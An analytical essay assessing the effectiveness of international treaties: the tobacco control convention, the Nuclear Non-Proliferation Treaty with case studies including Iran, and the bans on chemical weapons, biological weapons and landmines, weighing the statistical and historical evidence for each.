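Researchers disagree about how effective the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control has been, even though tobacco use is legal, common and fairly easy to measure. The convention took effect in 2005 and had 181 parties by 2018. It calls on them to tax tobacco, ban smoking in indoor public places, require health warnings and restrict advertising.

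In *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade*, Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues (2018) credit the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) with strengthening national policies and thereby reducing smoking. They report rapid progress on smoke-free laws, picture warnings and bans on sales to minors, slower progress on taxes and advertising, and little progress on keeping the tobacco industry out of policymaking. They also reviewed 128 studies of such measures and found consistent evidence that higher taxes, smoking bans, warnings and help with quitting reduce smoking or its harms. They cite an estimate that strong measures adopted between 2007 and 2014 averted nearly 22 million future premature deaths.

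A quasi-experimental study by Hoffman's group found no clear change in global cigarette consumption that could be attributed to the convention.

Both findings could be right, because a treaty reduces smoking only if it leads governments to adopt measures they would not otherwise have adopted, and those measures change what smokers do. Chung-Hall and colleagues have good evidence that the measures work. Their evidence that the convention caused the measures is weaker, because it relies heavily on progress reports from governments, some of which might have passed the same laws anyway. The estimate of 22 million averted deaths therefore includes any deaths that tobacco control would have averted without the treaty. The review was also not systematic, and they prepared it for an expert group that the convention's members had set up.

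Even if the convention reduced smoking in some countries, the effect could be hard to detect in global consumption. If it prompted new laws in countries that smoke 30% of the world's cigarettes, and those laws gradually cut smoking there by 10%, world consumption would end up 3% lower than otherwise. Over ten years, that is about 0.3% a year, which rising incomes in a few large countries could easily hide. Chung-Hall and colleagues themselves found limited progress on strong policies in many low- and middle-income countries, and weak enforcement almost everywhere.

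A global total can also miss a treaty's role in protecting an existing law. The tobacco industry used an investment agreement to challenge Uruguay's rule that warnings must cover 80% of the front and back of cigarette packs. Uruguay won, and *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* says the convention was of "paramount importance" to its defence. A defeat might have discouraged other governments from passing similar rules, but world cigarette sales figures would not show that effect.

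The convention probably sped up or protected some national laws, but affected world smoking too little or too gradually to detect. It may instead have mostly written down what health ministries already intended to do. To tell these apart, researchers could check whether governments became more likely to pass a particular law after ratifying than similar governments that had not yet ratified, and whether ministers had planned the law before the negotiations began.

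## Has the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons?

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them when he spoke, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. According to CSIS, dozens of countries have the money, scientists and technology to build a bomb. Supporters of the NPT often credit the treaty with keeping the number below what Kennedy feared.

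Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists 31 countries that have at least explored building nuclear weapons. Seventeen of them started a weapons programme, and ten acquired weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. The other 21 have so far gone without, but some of them gave up before the treaty existed, so it can't explain every case.

### Why a frightening forecast proves little

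Kennedy's warning is a poor estimate of what would have happened without the NPT. He was describing a possibility, and he had a reason to stress the danger because he was defending his pursuit of a nuclear test ban.

Experts kept making gloomy forecasts after the treaty was in place. When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the CIA reported that confidence in the NPT was falling. In 2004 a high-level UN panel warned of a "cascade of proliferation", but only North Korea has become a nuclear state since then. The later forecasters knew about the treaty and still expected too many nuclear states. Kennedy may have expected too many for the same reasons, so the treaty can't be credited with the whole gap between his forecast and the outcome.

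The pace of proliferation is slightly better evidence. Six countries built nuclear weapons in the first 25 years after 1945, or about one every four years. In the 56 years since the NPT took effect, only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built them, or one every 14 years, although the technology has become much easier to master. But the first countries to build the bomb were mostly those with the most money or the strongest reasons to want it, so the pace would probably have slowed without the treaty.

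None of the last four countries to build nuclear weapons did so under the treaty's inspections. India and Pakistan never joined, South Africa joined only when it was giving up its bombs, and North Korea left three years before its first test. CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. That record is impressive, but it would look the same if the countries that wanted the bomb simply stayed out of the treaty.

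### Members compared with outsiders

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using data from 1970 to 2000. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, based on characteristics such as its record of joining other treaties. They then matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. If the estimates were good, the two groups should have had similar intentions to begin with.

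CSIS reports that, in a matched sample, countries outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year. The chance for members was 1.14%, or 83% lower. At those annual rates, the chances over ten years would be about 50% for nonmembers and 11% for members.

These figures apply only to the kinds of countries in the matched sample. If every non-nuclear member had a 50% chance of pursuing the bomb within ten years of the treaty's disappearance, there would be around 90 weapons programmes in a decade, which nobody expects. The conversion from yearly to ten-year figures also treats each year as a new chance to start a programme. Programmes last for years, so if the yearly figures include some that were already running, the conversion overstates how many countries would start one.

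The matching cannot remove every difference between governments, because those that want a bomb have good reason to hide their intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests suggest that an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. A smaller difference could still mean the true effect is well below 83%.

Whether the treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons is unsettled. Of the 13 statistical studies covered by one review, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. All 13 relied on much the same few weapons programmes, so together they provide much less evidence than 13 independent studies would.

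Bressler, who wrote the CSIS articles, thinks the size of the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that the available data can't answer whatever method researchers use. Some countries joined because they had never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined under pressure from allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then prevented them from building it. In others, the government that joined didn't want the bomb but a later one did, and it hesitated to leave because expelling the inspectors would have revealed its plans. The data show only that all these countries joined, and each has a motive to pretend it never wanted the bomb. Even so, Bressler considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, and concludes from the historical evidence that the treaty has probably made the bomb harder to build and programmes easier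 to stop.

The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow reached a more confident conclusion in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022). He argues that governments are more willing to give up the bomb if they expect their neighbours to do the same, and that they base this expectation on the treaty's recent record. The book supports this argument with archival histories of Australia's and Switzerland's decisions to ratify, and with data on which states joined and when. Statistical tests on members' weapons programmes, and Japan's debates about the bomb, suggest that members also comply more when few others have recently cheated.

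If Kaplow is right, comparing members with outsiders could understate the treaty's effect, because each member's restraint may reassure outsiders too. But the treaty would be more fragile than it looks. The forty-state example treated each government's decision as independent, but if cheating encourages more cheating, a treaty can go decades with few violations and then suffer many at once.

Kaplow does not think the whole system works well. It has helped to spread nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly, Kaplow finds, because the treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Punishment has also been inconsistent. Kaplow's chapter *Enforcement* (2022) shows that violators who belong to more of the regime's agreements are less likely to face severe penalties. For example, when South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount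 of uranium, the IAEA's board did not report the country to the Security Council. Other governments may have been right that South Korea was no threat, but uneven enforcement makes the rules harder to defend to countries like Iran.

### Was it the treaty or American power?

Most of the treaty's 191 members have never had a nuclear weapons programme, and the treaty is not the reason that countries such as Fiji have no bomb. Countries that were tempted to build one may have held back for several other reasons. Nuclear weapons are expensive, and generals often prefer tanks and aircraft. American allies such as West Germany and Japan had less need for a bomb of their own because the United States promised to defend them. Miller's work on sanctions suggests that many leaders held back because their countries depended on American trade or protection and risked losing it.

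Cooperation among suppliers mattered too. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 device, relying only on India's promise to use the reactor peacefully. Seven supplier countries began meeting the following year and agreed on a list of export controls by 1977. France was one of them, although it did not join the NPT until 1992. States could therefore cooperate on controlling nuclear technology even when a major supplier rejected the treaty.

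Another explanation is that the treaty was a deal between the superpowers. China's first nuclear test in 1964 surprised both the United States and the Soviet Union, and Coe and Vaynman argued in a 2015 paper that the two then colluded to keep nuclear weapons from their own allies and everyone else. This explains the treaty's early years well, but it explains less well why Argentina and Brazil joined after the Cold War, or why members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely.

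These explanations are tied to the treaty. American laws of the 1970s cut off aid to countries that traded in sensitive nuclear equipment without accepting full IAEA safeguards, so the sanctions relied on the inspection system. Threats are also more useful when inspectors can identify which countries to target.

When two measures depend on each other like this, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose that 15 countries would build the bomb if there were no inspections and no threats. Inspections alone would reduce the number to 13, threats alone to 12, and both together to 5. With both in place, removing inspections would add 7 nuclear states, and removing threats instead would add 8. Those effects sum to 15, but the two measures together prevent only 10 countries from building the bomb. Someone who says that American power prevented most of the spread and someone who says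 that the treaty was essential could both be right.

### Six countries that wanted the bomb

Sweden's experience supports the sceptics. It began studying nuclear weapons in 1945 and had the expertise to build them by the 1960s. But the programme competed with conventional forces for money, public opposition grew, and many Swedes assumed that the United States would help in a war with the Soviet Union. The government had largely given up the idea before the NPT opened for signature in 1968, so joining mainly confirmed a decision it had already made.

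South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, after Canada made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor. It already had a weapons programme, which President Park Chung-hee had started after the United States withdrew some 20,000 troops. Ratification was not enough to stop his government from trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. It gave up the purchase in early 1976, after the United States threatened both a reactor loan and the alliance.

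Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but secretly worked towards a weapon. American pressure halted the work in 1977 and again in 1988, when a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of it. Both countries depended on the United States for their survival, and the treaty might well have failed in each without that leverage.

Iraq is the worst failure of inspection. Before 1991, Iraq did some of its secret work beside buildings that IAEA inspectors visited. CSIS reports that coalition forces found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a bomb. Arms control experts later estimated that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. The programme stopped only because of a war fought over Kuwait, not over nuclear weapons.

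Inspections went much better after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors far more power than the NPT did. They oversaw the destruction of Iraq's nuclear facilities. In early 2003, inspectors reported no evidence of active programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. They were right, but the Bush administration disagreed and invaded anyway. The contrast with the 1980s suggests that access makes a big difference, though Iraq's defeat and the severe sanctions against it may also explain some of the improvement.

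Libya's king signed the treaty in 1968, and Muammar Gaddafi, who overthrew him, ratified it in 1975. Gaddafi still tried to get a bomb and bought uranium centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Inspectors did not uncover the programme. He gave it up in December 2003 after years of sanctions, secret talks with Britain and the United States, and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. The treaty's main contribution was to supply a trusted agency to check that the programme was gone.

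In North Korea, the inspectors did their job. The country joined the treaty in 1985, and by 1992 IAEA measurements suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium production for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in October 2006. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues for judging detection separately from enforcement, which was never the IAEA's job. In the 14 years between the first clear warning and the first test, other governments could not agree on any action that would stop North Korea and have consequences they were willing to accept.

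None of these six governments gave up a serious programme because of the treaty alone, which counts against the idea that a treaty commitment can restrain a determined leader. But the six cases leave out any government that the treaty deterred from starting. Together with Fuhrmann and Lupu's results, the cases make it likely that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, mostly by helping powerful states detect weapons programmes and act against them. The size of the effect is still very uncertain, and it would not be surprising if the true effect were half the published estimate.

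### The promise to disarm

The NPT has done much less to reduce the arsenals that states already had when they signed it. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because of the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. Article VI, the promise to negotiate on disarmament, may have encouraged some of those agreements, but it is hard to find a case where it forced a nuclear power to give up weapons it wanted to keep.

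New START, the last of these agreements, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) points out that the treaty's expiry in February 2026 left the American and Russian arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. President Putin had proposed that both countries respect the old limits for another year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, President Trump declined and said he would seek a new kind of agreement that includes China. China, which is expanding its arsenal quickly, has said it has no interest in the American proposal.

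The treaty's review conference in April and May 2026, the third in a row to fail, broke down largely over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. In 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant its army was occupying, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

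In 2026, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove commitments to disarm from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that they cut even a call to discuss disarmament urgently. A request for "constructive dialogue" remained. Kimball argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

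The failed conferences are weak evidence of how well the treaty works. The 2000 conference agreed on a final document, but North Korea announced its withdrawal less than three years later. Many countries joined the treaty after the 1980 conference ended in discord. Because the conferences require consensus, their outcomes mostly reflect relations between the most hostile members at the time. Chatham House still calls the treaty's record on stopping new nuclear states "impressive", while warning that the system is under strain.

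The broken promise could still matter in the long run. According to the United Nations, its disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters after the conference that nuclear powers are wrong to assume that other countries will keep their side of the bargain regardless. So far, those countries mostly have kept it. North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty, and it left to build a bomb rather than to protest against other countries keeping theirs. Most non-nuclear members seem to value their neighbours' restraint enough to stay in a treaty they consider unfair.

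### Iran

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 under the Shah, and the Islamic Republic inherited its membership. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran denies ever seeking a bomb. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed a series of sanctions. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions in exchange for inspections and tight limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and the UN sanctions came back in 2025.

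On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in before the twelve-day war ended. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

The bombs destroyed much of Iran's nuclear programme, and outsiders lost most of their knowledge of it. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that they have visited only the Bushehr power plant. By the IAEA's last count, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% needed for weapons. That could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency should check this material every month but has been unable to for well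 over a year. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started.

In September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. New penalties are unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the move, can veto any sanctions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA told the board that the strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Two months later, he complained that critics were confusing cause and effect and blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by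 Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

He has a point, though a self-serving one. Iran has asked the IAEA to keep what inspectors learn confidential, and a government that expects more air strikes has reason not to show foreigners where its uranium is. Coe and Vaynman described the same trade-off in the case of Iraq, and as in Iraq, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is afraid of attack or hiding something.

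Iran's parliament is openly debating whether to leave the treaty. The Egyptian news site Vetogate reports in *Iranian parliamentary proposal to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) that a member filed an urgent withdrawal bill in September, arguing that membership now brings only harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliament's security committee, told the site that senior officials had decided against leaving. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a weapon, because even discussing withdrawal could harm the country. By November members were also debating a possible change in Iran's nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November the security committee's chairman said that parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership asked for one, according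 to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026).

Ardestani's remark is a rare public admission of how the treaty can restrain a government that no longer supports it. Leaving would reveal Iran's intentions to its enemies before it had a nuclear weapon to deter them. The same reasoning could lead Iran to build a bomb first and leave afterwards.

People will draw large conclusions from whatever Iran does next. Most outcomes would support only small ones:

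| What Iran does | What it would suggest | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and readmits inspectors | Its leaders still see some value in membership, or in what they can get for it | That the treaty restrained them, since fear of more bombing could lead to the same choice |
| Stays, keeps inspectors out and builds nothing | Very little | That the treaty worked, or that the bombing did |
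| Leaves and builds a bomb | The treaty cannot hold a member that has come under attack and thinks a bomb would protect it | That the treaty had not delayed Iran for decades, or that it does not restrain others |
| Builds a bomb in secret as a member | A country can stay in the treaty while shutting out its inspectors, and nobody can make it let them back in | That inspectors with normal access would have missed it |

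The last outcome would do the most damage, because it would be the first time a member built a bomb while under the treaty. People would still argue about whether Iran would have built one if its sites under IAEA safeguards had not been bombed. Advocates of the strikes could reply that Iran would have built one sooner without them.

Iran's choice will probably matter less for the treaty than what other governments learn from it. Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programme in 2003 and lost power in 2011 as NATO aircraft bombed his forces. Two nuclear-armed states attacked Iran, which had stayed in the treaty and had no bomb, while nobody has invaded North Korea since it left the treaty and built one. A leader considering a weapons programme could reasonably conclude that the treaty offers little protection and that the dangerous time is before the bomb is ready.

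Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would build a nuclear bomb if Iran did. If an Iranian test led Saudi Arabia and then Turkey or Egypt to start programmes, it would support Kaplow's view that compliance depends on how others behave, and Kennedy's number would look less far-fetched. If they held back despite an Iranian test, that would be some of the best evidence yet that something restrains them. Researchers would need further archival evidence to tell whether it was the treaty or American pressure.

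## Have the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines worked?

Unlike the NPT, the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines make no exceptions. The United States, Russia and China belong to both the chemical and the biological conventions, but only the chemical one has inspectors. The Mine Ban Treaty has no permanent inspectors, and none of the three countries has joined it.

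### Destroying the declared stocks

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons it holds, the factories that made them, and the civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern. The convention sorts the main chemicals into three schedules. Nerve agents such as sarin are on Schedule 1, and a member may keep no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use in bulk to make plastics.

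Inspectors count and seal the declared weapons, then monitor their destruction. They also make about 240 routine visits to civilian plants in a normal year to check that each plant's production matches its declaration.

Any member can demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, and the host may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a frivolous demand, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Negotiators wanted inspections to reveal violations without revealing military secrets, so the host may cover equipment, shut down computers and limit inspectors to a random sample of rooms. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that others would demand inspections in return, or that a search that found nothing would clear a country that was cheating.

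All declared chemical weapons stockpiles, which the OPCW puts at 72,304 tonnes, have been destroyed. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. India, South Korea, Syria, Libya, Albania and Iraq declared most of the rest. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023).

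Both countries missed the original 2007 deadline by at least ten years, but neither seems to have been trying to keep its stock. Russia was short of money until foreign governments helped pay for its destruction plants, and Americans who lived near the depots objected to incinerators. This fits the management school's view that states often break treaties because compliance is hard.

### Would armies have given up gas anyway?

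Many armies had lost interest in gas before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993. Gas works poorly against troops with masks and protective suits, the wind can blow it back, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needs it as a deterrent. In 1985 the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stock, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each.

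If the two countries had carried out the 1990 agreement and gone no further, they would have kept 10,000 of their roughly 70,000 tonnes. On that estimate, the convention accounts for only about a seventh of the destruction there. The estimate is shaky because the 1990 agreement never took effect and was partly meant to help the talks on a worldwide ban. The United States had also wanted to keep a small reserve until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the convention, but it dropped this demand in 1991 to help finish the negotiations. Destroying the last few thousand tonnes mattered because they would still have been a large arsenal.

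Gas has been much more useful against people without protection. Iraq fired mustard gas and nerve agents at Iranian troops in the 1980s, causing tens of thousands of casualties, and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. Iraq had long been a party to the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions for the attacks.

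South Korea is some of the best evidence that the Chemical Weapons Convention did more than get rid of old stocks. It finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2008, although its defence ministry estimates that North Korea, which has never joined, holds 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. India declared a stock in 1997 after denying that it had one, and destroyed that too. Neither case is conclusive. South Korea has a modern army and an American ally, so it could give up chemical weapons more easily than North Korea could.

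Some countries outside the convention seem to have kept chemical weapons. North Korea apparently has, and outsiders have long suspected Egypt and Israel of having them too. This suggests that the weapons had not simply become obsolete. But the states with the strongest reasons to keep them were also the least likely to join, so comparing members with non-members may overstate the convention's effect. The convention probably had little influence on the superpowers' decision to cut their stocks, more on their decision to cut to zero, and the most on middle powers that might otherwise have kept a reserve.

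### Poison after the ban

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, three weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400, in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States was threatening air strikes, and Russia helped arrange Syria's membership as the alternative. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had taken the last of these away by mid-2014, during the country's civil war.

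Syrian forces went on gassing people, mostly with chlorine. The convention bans chlorine as a weapon but allows it for other uses, because waterworks need it. Some sarin also remained, and in April 2017 it killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019. It attributed 98% of them to the government. About 90% of the attacks came after the one in Ghouta.

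Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons from Syria very likely saved lives, partly by shifting the government from sarin to chlorine. There were more attacks after the disarmament than before it, but chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin, and the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta probably killed more people than all the later attacks combined. However, the government was still willing to use chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

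In Syria, enforcing the chemical weapons ban proved harder than investigating violations. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, but Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in November 2017. OPCW members responded in 2018 by giving the organisation's staff the power to name culprits. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. Syria did not lose its OPCW vote until 2021, long after most of the attacks.

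The inspectors had also suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could prove how much was missing only after Assad fell. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The new government destroyed its first chemical missile in November, Shatta reported for Syria's state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

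Russia also had more than it declared. Inspectors confirmed in September 2017 that its declared stock had been destroyed. Less than six months later, somebody smeared a Soviet-designed nerve agent called Novichok on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found the perfume bottle that had held the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack. In 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW confirmed the type of poison in both cases. Russia denies responsibility for both.

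An assassin needs only a few grams of nerve agent, which a small laboratory can make, so routine inspections were never likely to find it. The poisonings suggest that Russia kept the knowledge and at least some of the agent, but they do not mean that the 40,000 tonnes still exist. In 2019, members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1.

In Ukraine, the main accusations concern weaker chemicals. The United States said in 2024 that Russian forces had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive soldiers out of their trenches. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in 2025 that such use had become widespread. The OPCW has found CS, a tear gas that police may use but that is banned as a weapon of war, in samples from the front. It did not say who had used the gas, because Ukraine had asked for technical help, not a finding of guilt. Russia denies the accusations.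 It lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023, when too few members voted for it.

There is no public evidence that Russia has used nerve agents on the battlefield, even in a long war with heavy losses. The ban may be part of the reason, but Russia may also fear a stronger Western response or judge that drones and artillery work better.

### Germs without inspectors

When negotiators were drafting the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, and the United States did not insist on them. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, so his administration thought it had little to lose from a ban without checks.

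Verifying a ban on biological weapons also looked nearly impossible. Destroying 40,000 tonnes of nerve agent and mustard gas sets a chemical arsenal back by years, but a laboratory can keep a few frozen vials of anthrax and grow tonnes of it when needed. Inspectors who counted stocks would therefore learn little about what weapons a country could have a few months later.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official texts of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it expanded its germ weapons programme after signing. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and built a plant in Kazakhstan that could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in a war.

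In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. The truth came out mainly through insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed. Researchers who then went to Sverdlovsk found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

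The convention seems to have done little to restrain the Soviet military. The need for secrecy must have made its germ weapons programme slower and more expensive, but the programme still became the largest in history. The United States had given up its own germ weapons three years before the convention, so the Soviet Union would have had an advantage over it even without the ban. This weakens the argument that the ban encouraged the Soviet programme by making a hidden arsenal more useful against rivals that had none.

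There is some evidence that inspectors could have caught the programme. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites and found chambers built for testing germs with explosives, as well as signs of work on smallpox. The team knew where to look from what Pasechnik had told Western intelligence.

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported tonnes more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological warfare agents, and admitted much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month. Getting the first admission took the inspectors four years, even with powers that Iraq accepted only because it had lost the war. So inspection can expose a large biological weapons programme, especially with help from intelligence, but a programme confined to a few rooms would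 be much harder to find.

Governments tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. After six years of talks, negotiators had a draft protocol that would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept some randomly chosen visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. At the review conference that December, American delegates proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the meeting broke up.

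Supporters of the protocol thought that declarations and visits would make a big programme harder to disguise, though they never claimed that it would catch everyone. The size of Biopreparat suggests they had a point. The American objection is stronger for small programmes. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, where work with anthrax was legal.

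As of December 2026, talks still have not produced a replacement. The working group on verification can only recommend measures, so governments would still have to negotiate and ratify any binding inspection system. Without one, accusations are hard to test. In 2022, Russia made the first formal complaint under the convention, alleging that the United States was supporting a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. In the Security Council, only China voted with Russia to open an investigation. The other members had good reason to doubt the claim, but the convention had no inspectors who could have settled it.

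No state is known to have mounted a large germ attack since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but such attacks were also rare before it. The only clear case between 1925 and 1972 was Japan's use of plague and other diseases in its war against China. If wars with such attacks occurred at random, on average once every 47 years, there would be a 32% chance of none in the 54 years since 1972, even if the convention had no effect. If the convention had halved the rate, the chance would be 56%. Someone who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should therefore raise their probability that the convention halved the rate from 50% to only 64%.

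An attack can also be mistaken for a natural outbreak. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among food handlers until the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers a year later. A lack of attacks also doesn't show that a country has no biological weapons. The Soviet Union built an arsenal of them and, as far as anyone has shown, never used it in a war.

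### Fewer mines, but more victims again

Mines are harder to hide than biological weapons because they continue to cause casualties. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, citing the latest Landmine Monitor, the annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. About 84% were civilians. The total is 10% higher than in 2024 and the highest since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a charity that clears mines.

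That is about 19 people a day, compared with the Monitor's counts of about 25 in 1999 and nine in 2013, so roughly two-thirds of the earlier improvement has been lost. Researchers probably missed more victims in 1999 than they do now. If so, the real number fell more at first, and has since risen less, than the recorded number.

Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, accounted for half of the casualties in 2025. In Myanmar, the army and its opponents are both laying new mines. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half because people were going home after the war. The treaty also covers only some of the explosives that cause these casualties. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, and improvised ones caused 2,077. Unexploded shells and bombs, anti-vehicle mines and unidentified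 mines caused most of the rest.

The treaty's record on stockpiles is much better. Ninety-four members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Many of those mines would have stayed in storage anyway, but if even one in a thousand would eventually have hurt somebody, destroying them prevented 55,000 casualties. Greece and Ukraine are behind schedule, having missed their deadlines in 2008 and 2010.

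Clearing mined land has been slower. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 99 states had mined land in 1999 and 57 did in 2024, and that 32 members have now cleared every minefield they knew of. MAG counts at least 65 states and other areas if suspected cases are included. Its *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance teams destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025. Donors might have paid for much of this work without a treaty, but the treaty gives affected countries deadlines and a basis for asking for help.

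About 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. The 2025 Monitor lists 12 that still do or have not ruled it out, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing them. Exports had nearly stopped until the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024, apparently reversing the export moratorium it had kept since 1992. Iran has also been advertising mines for sale.

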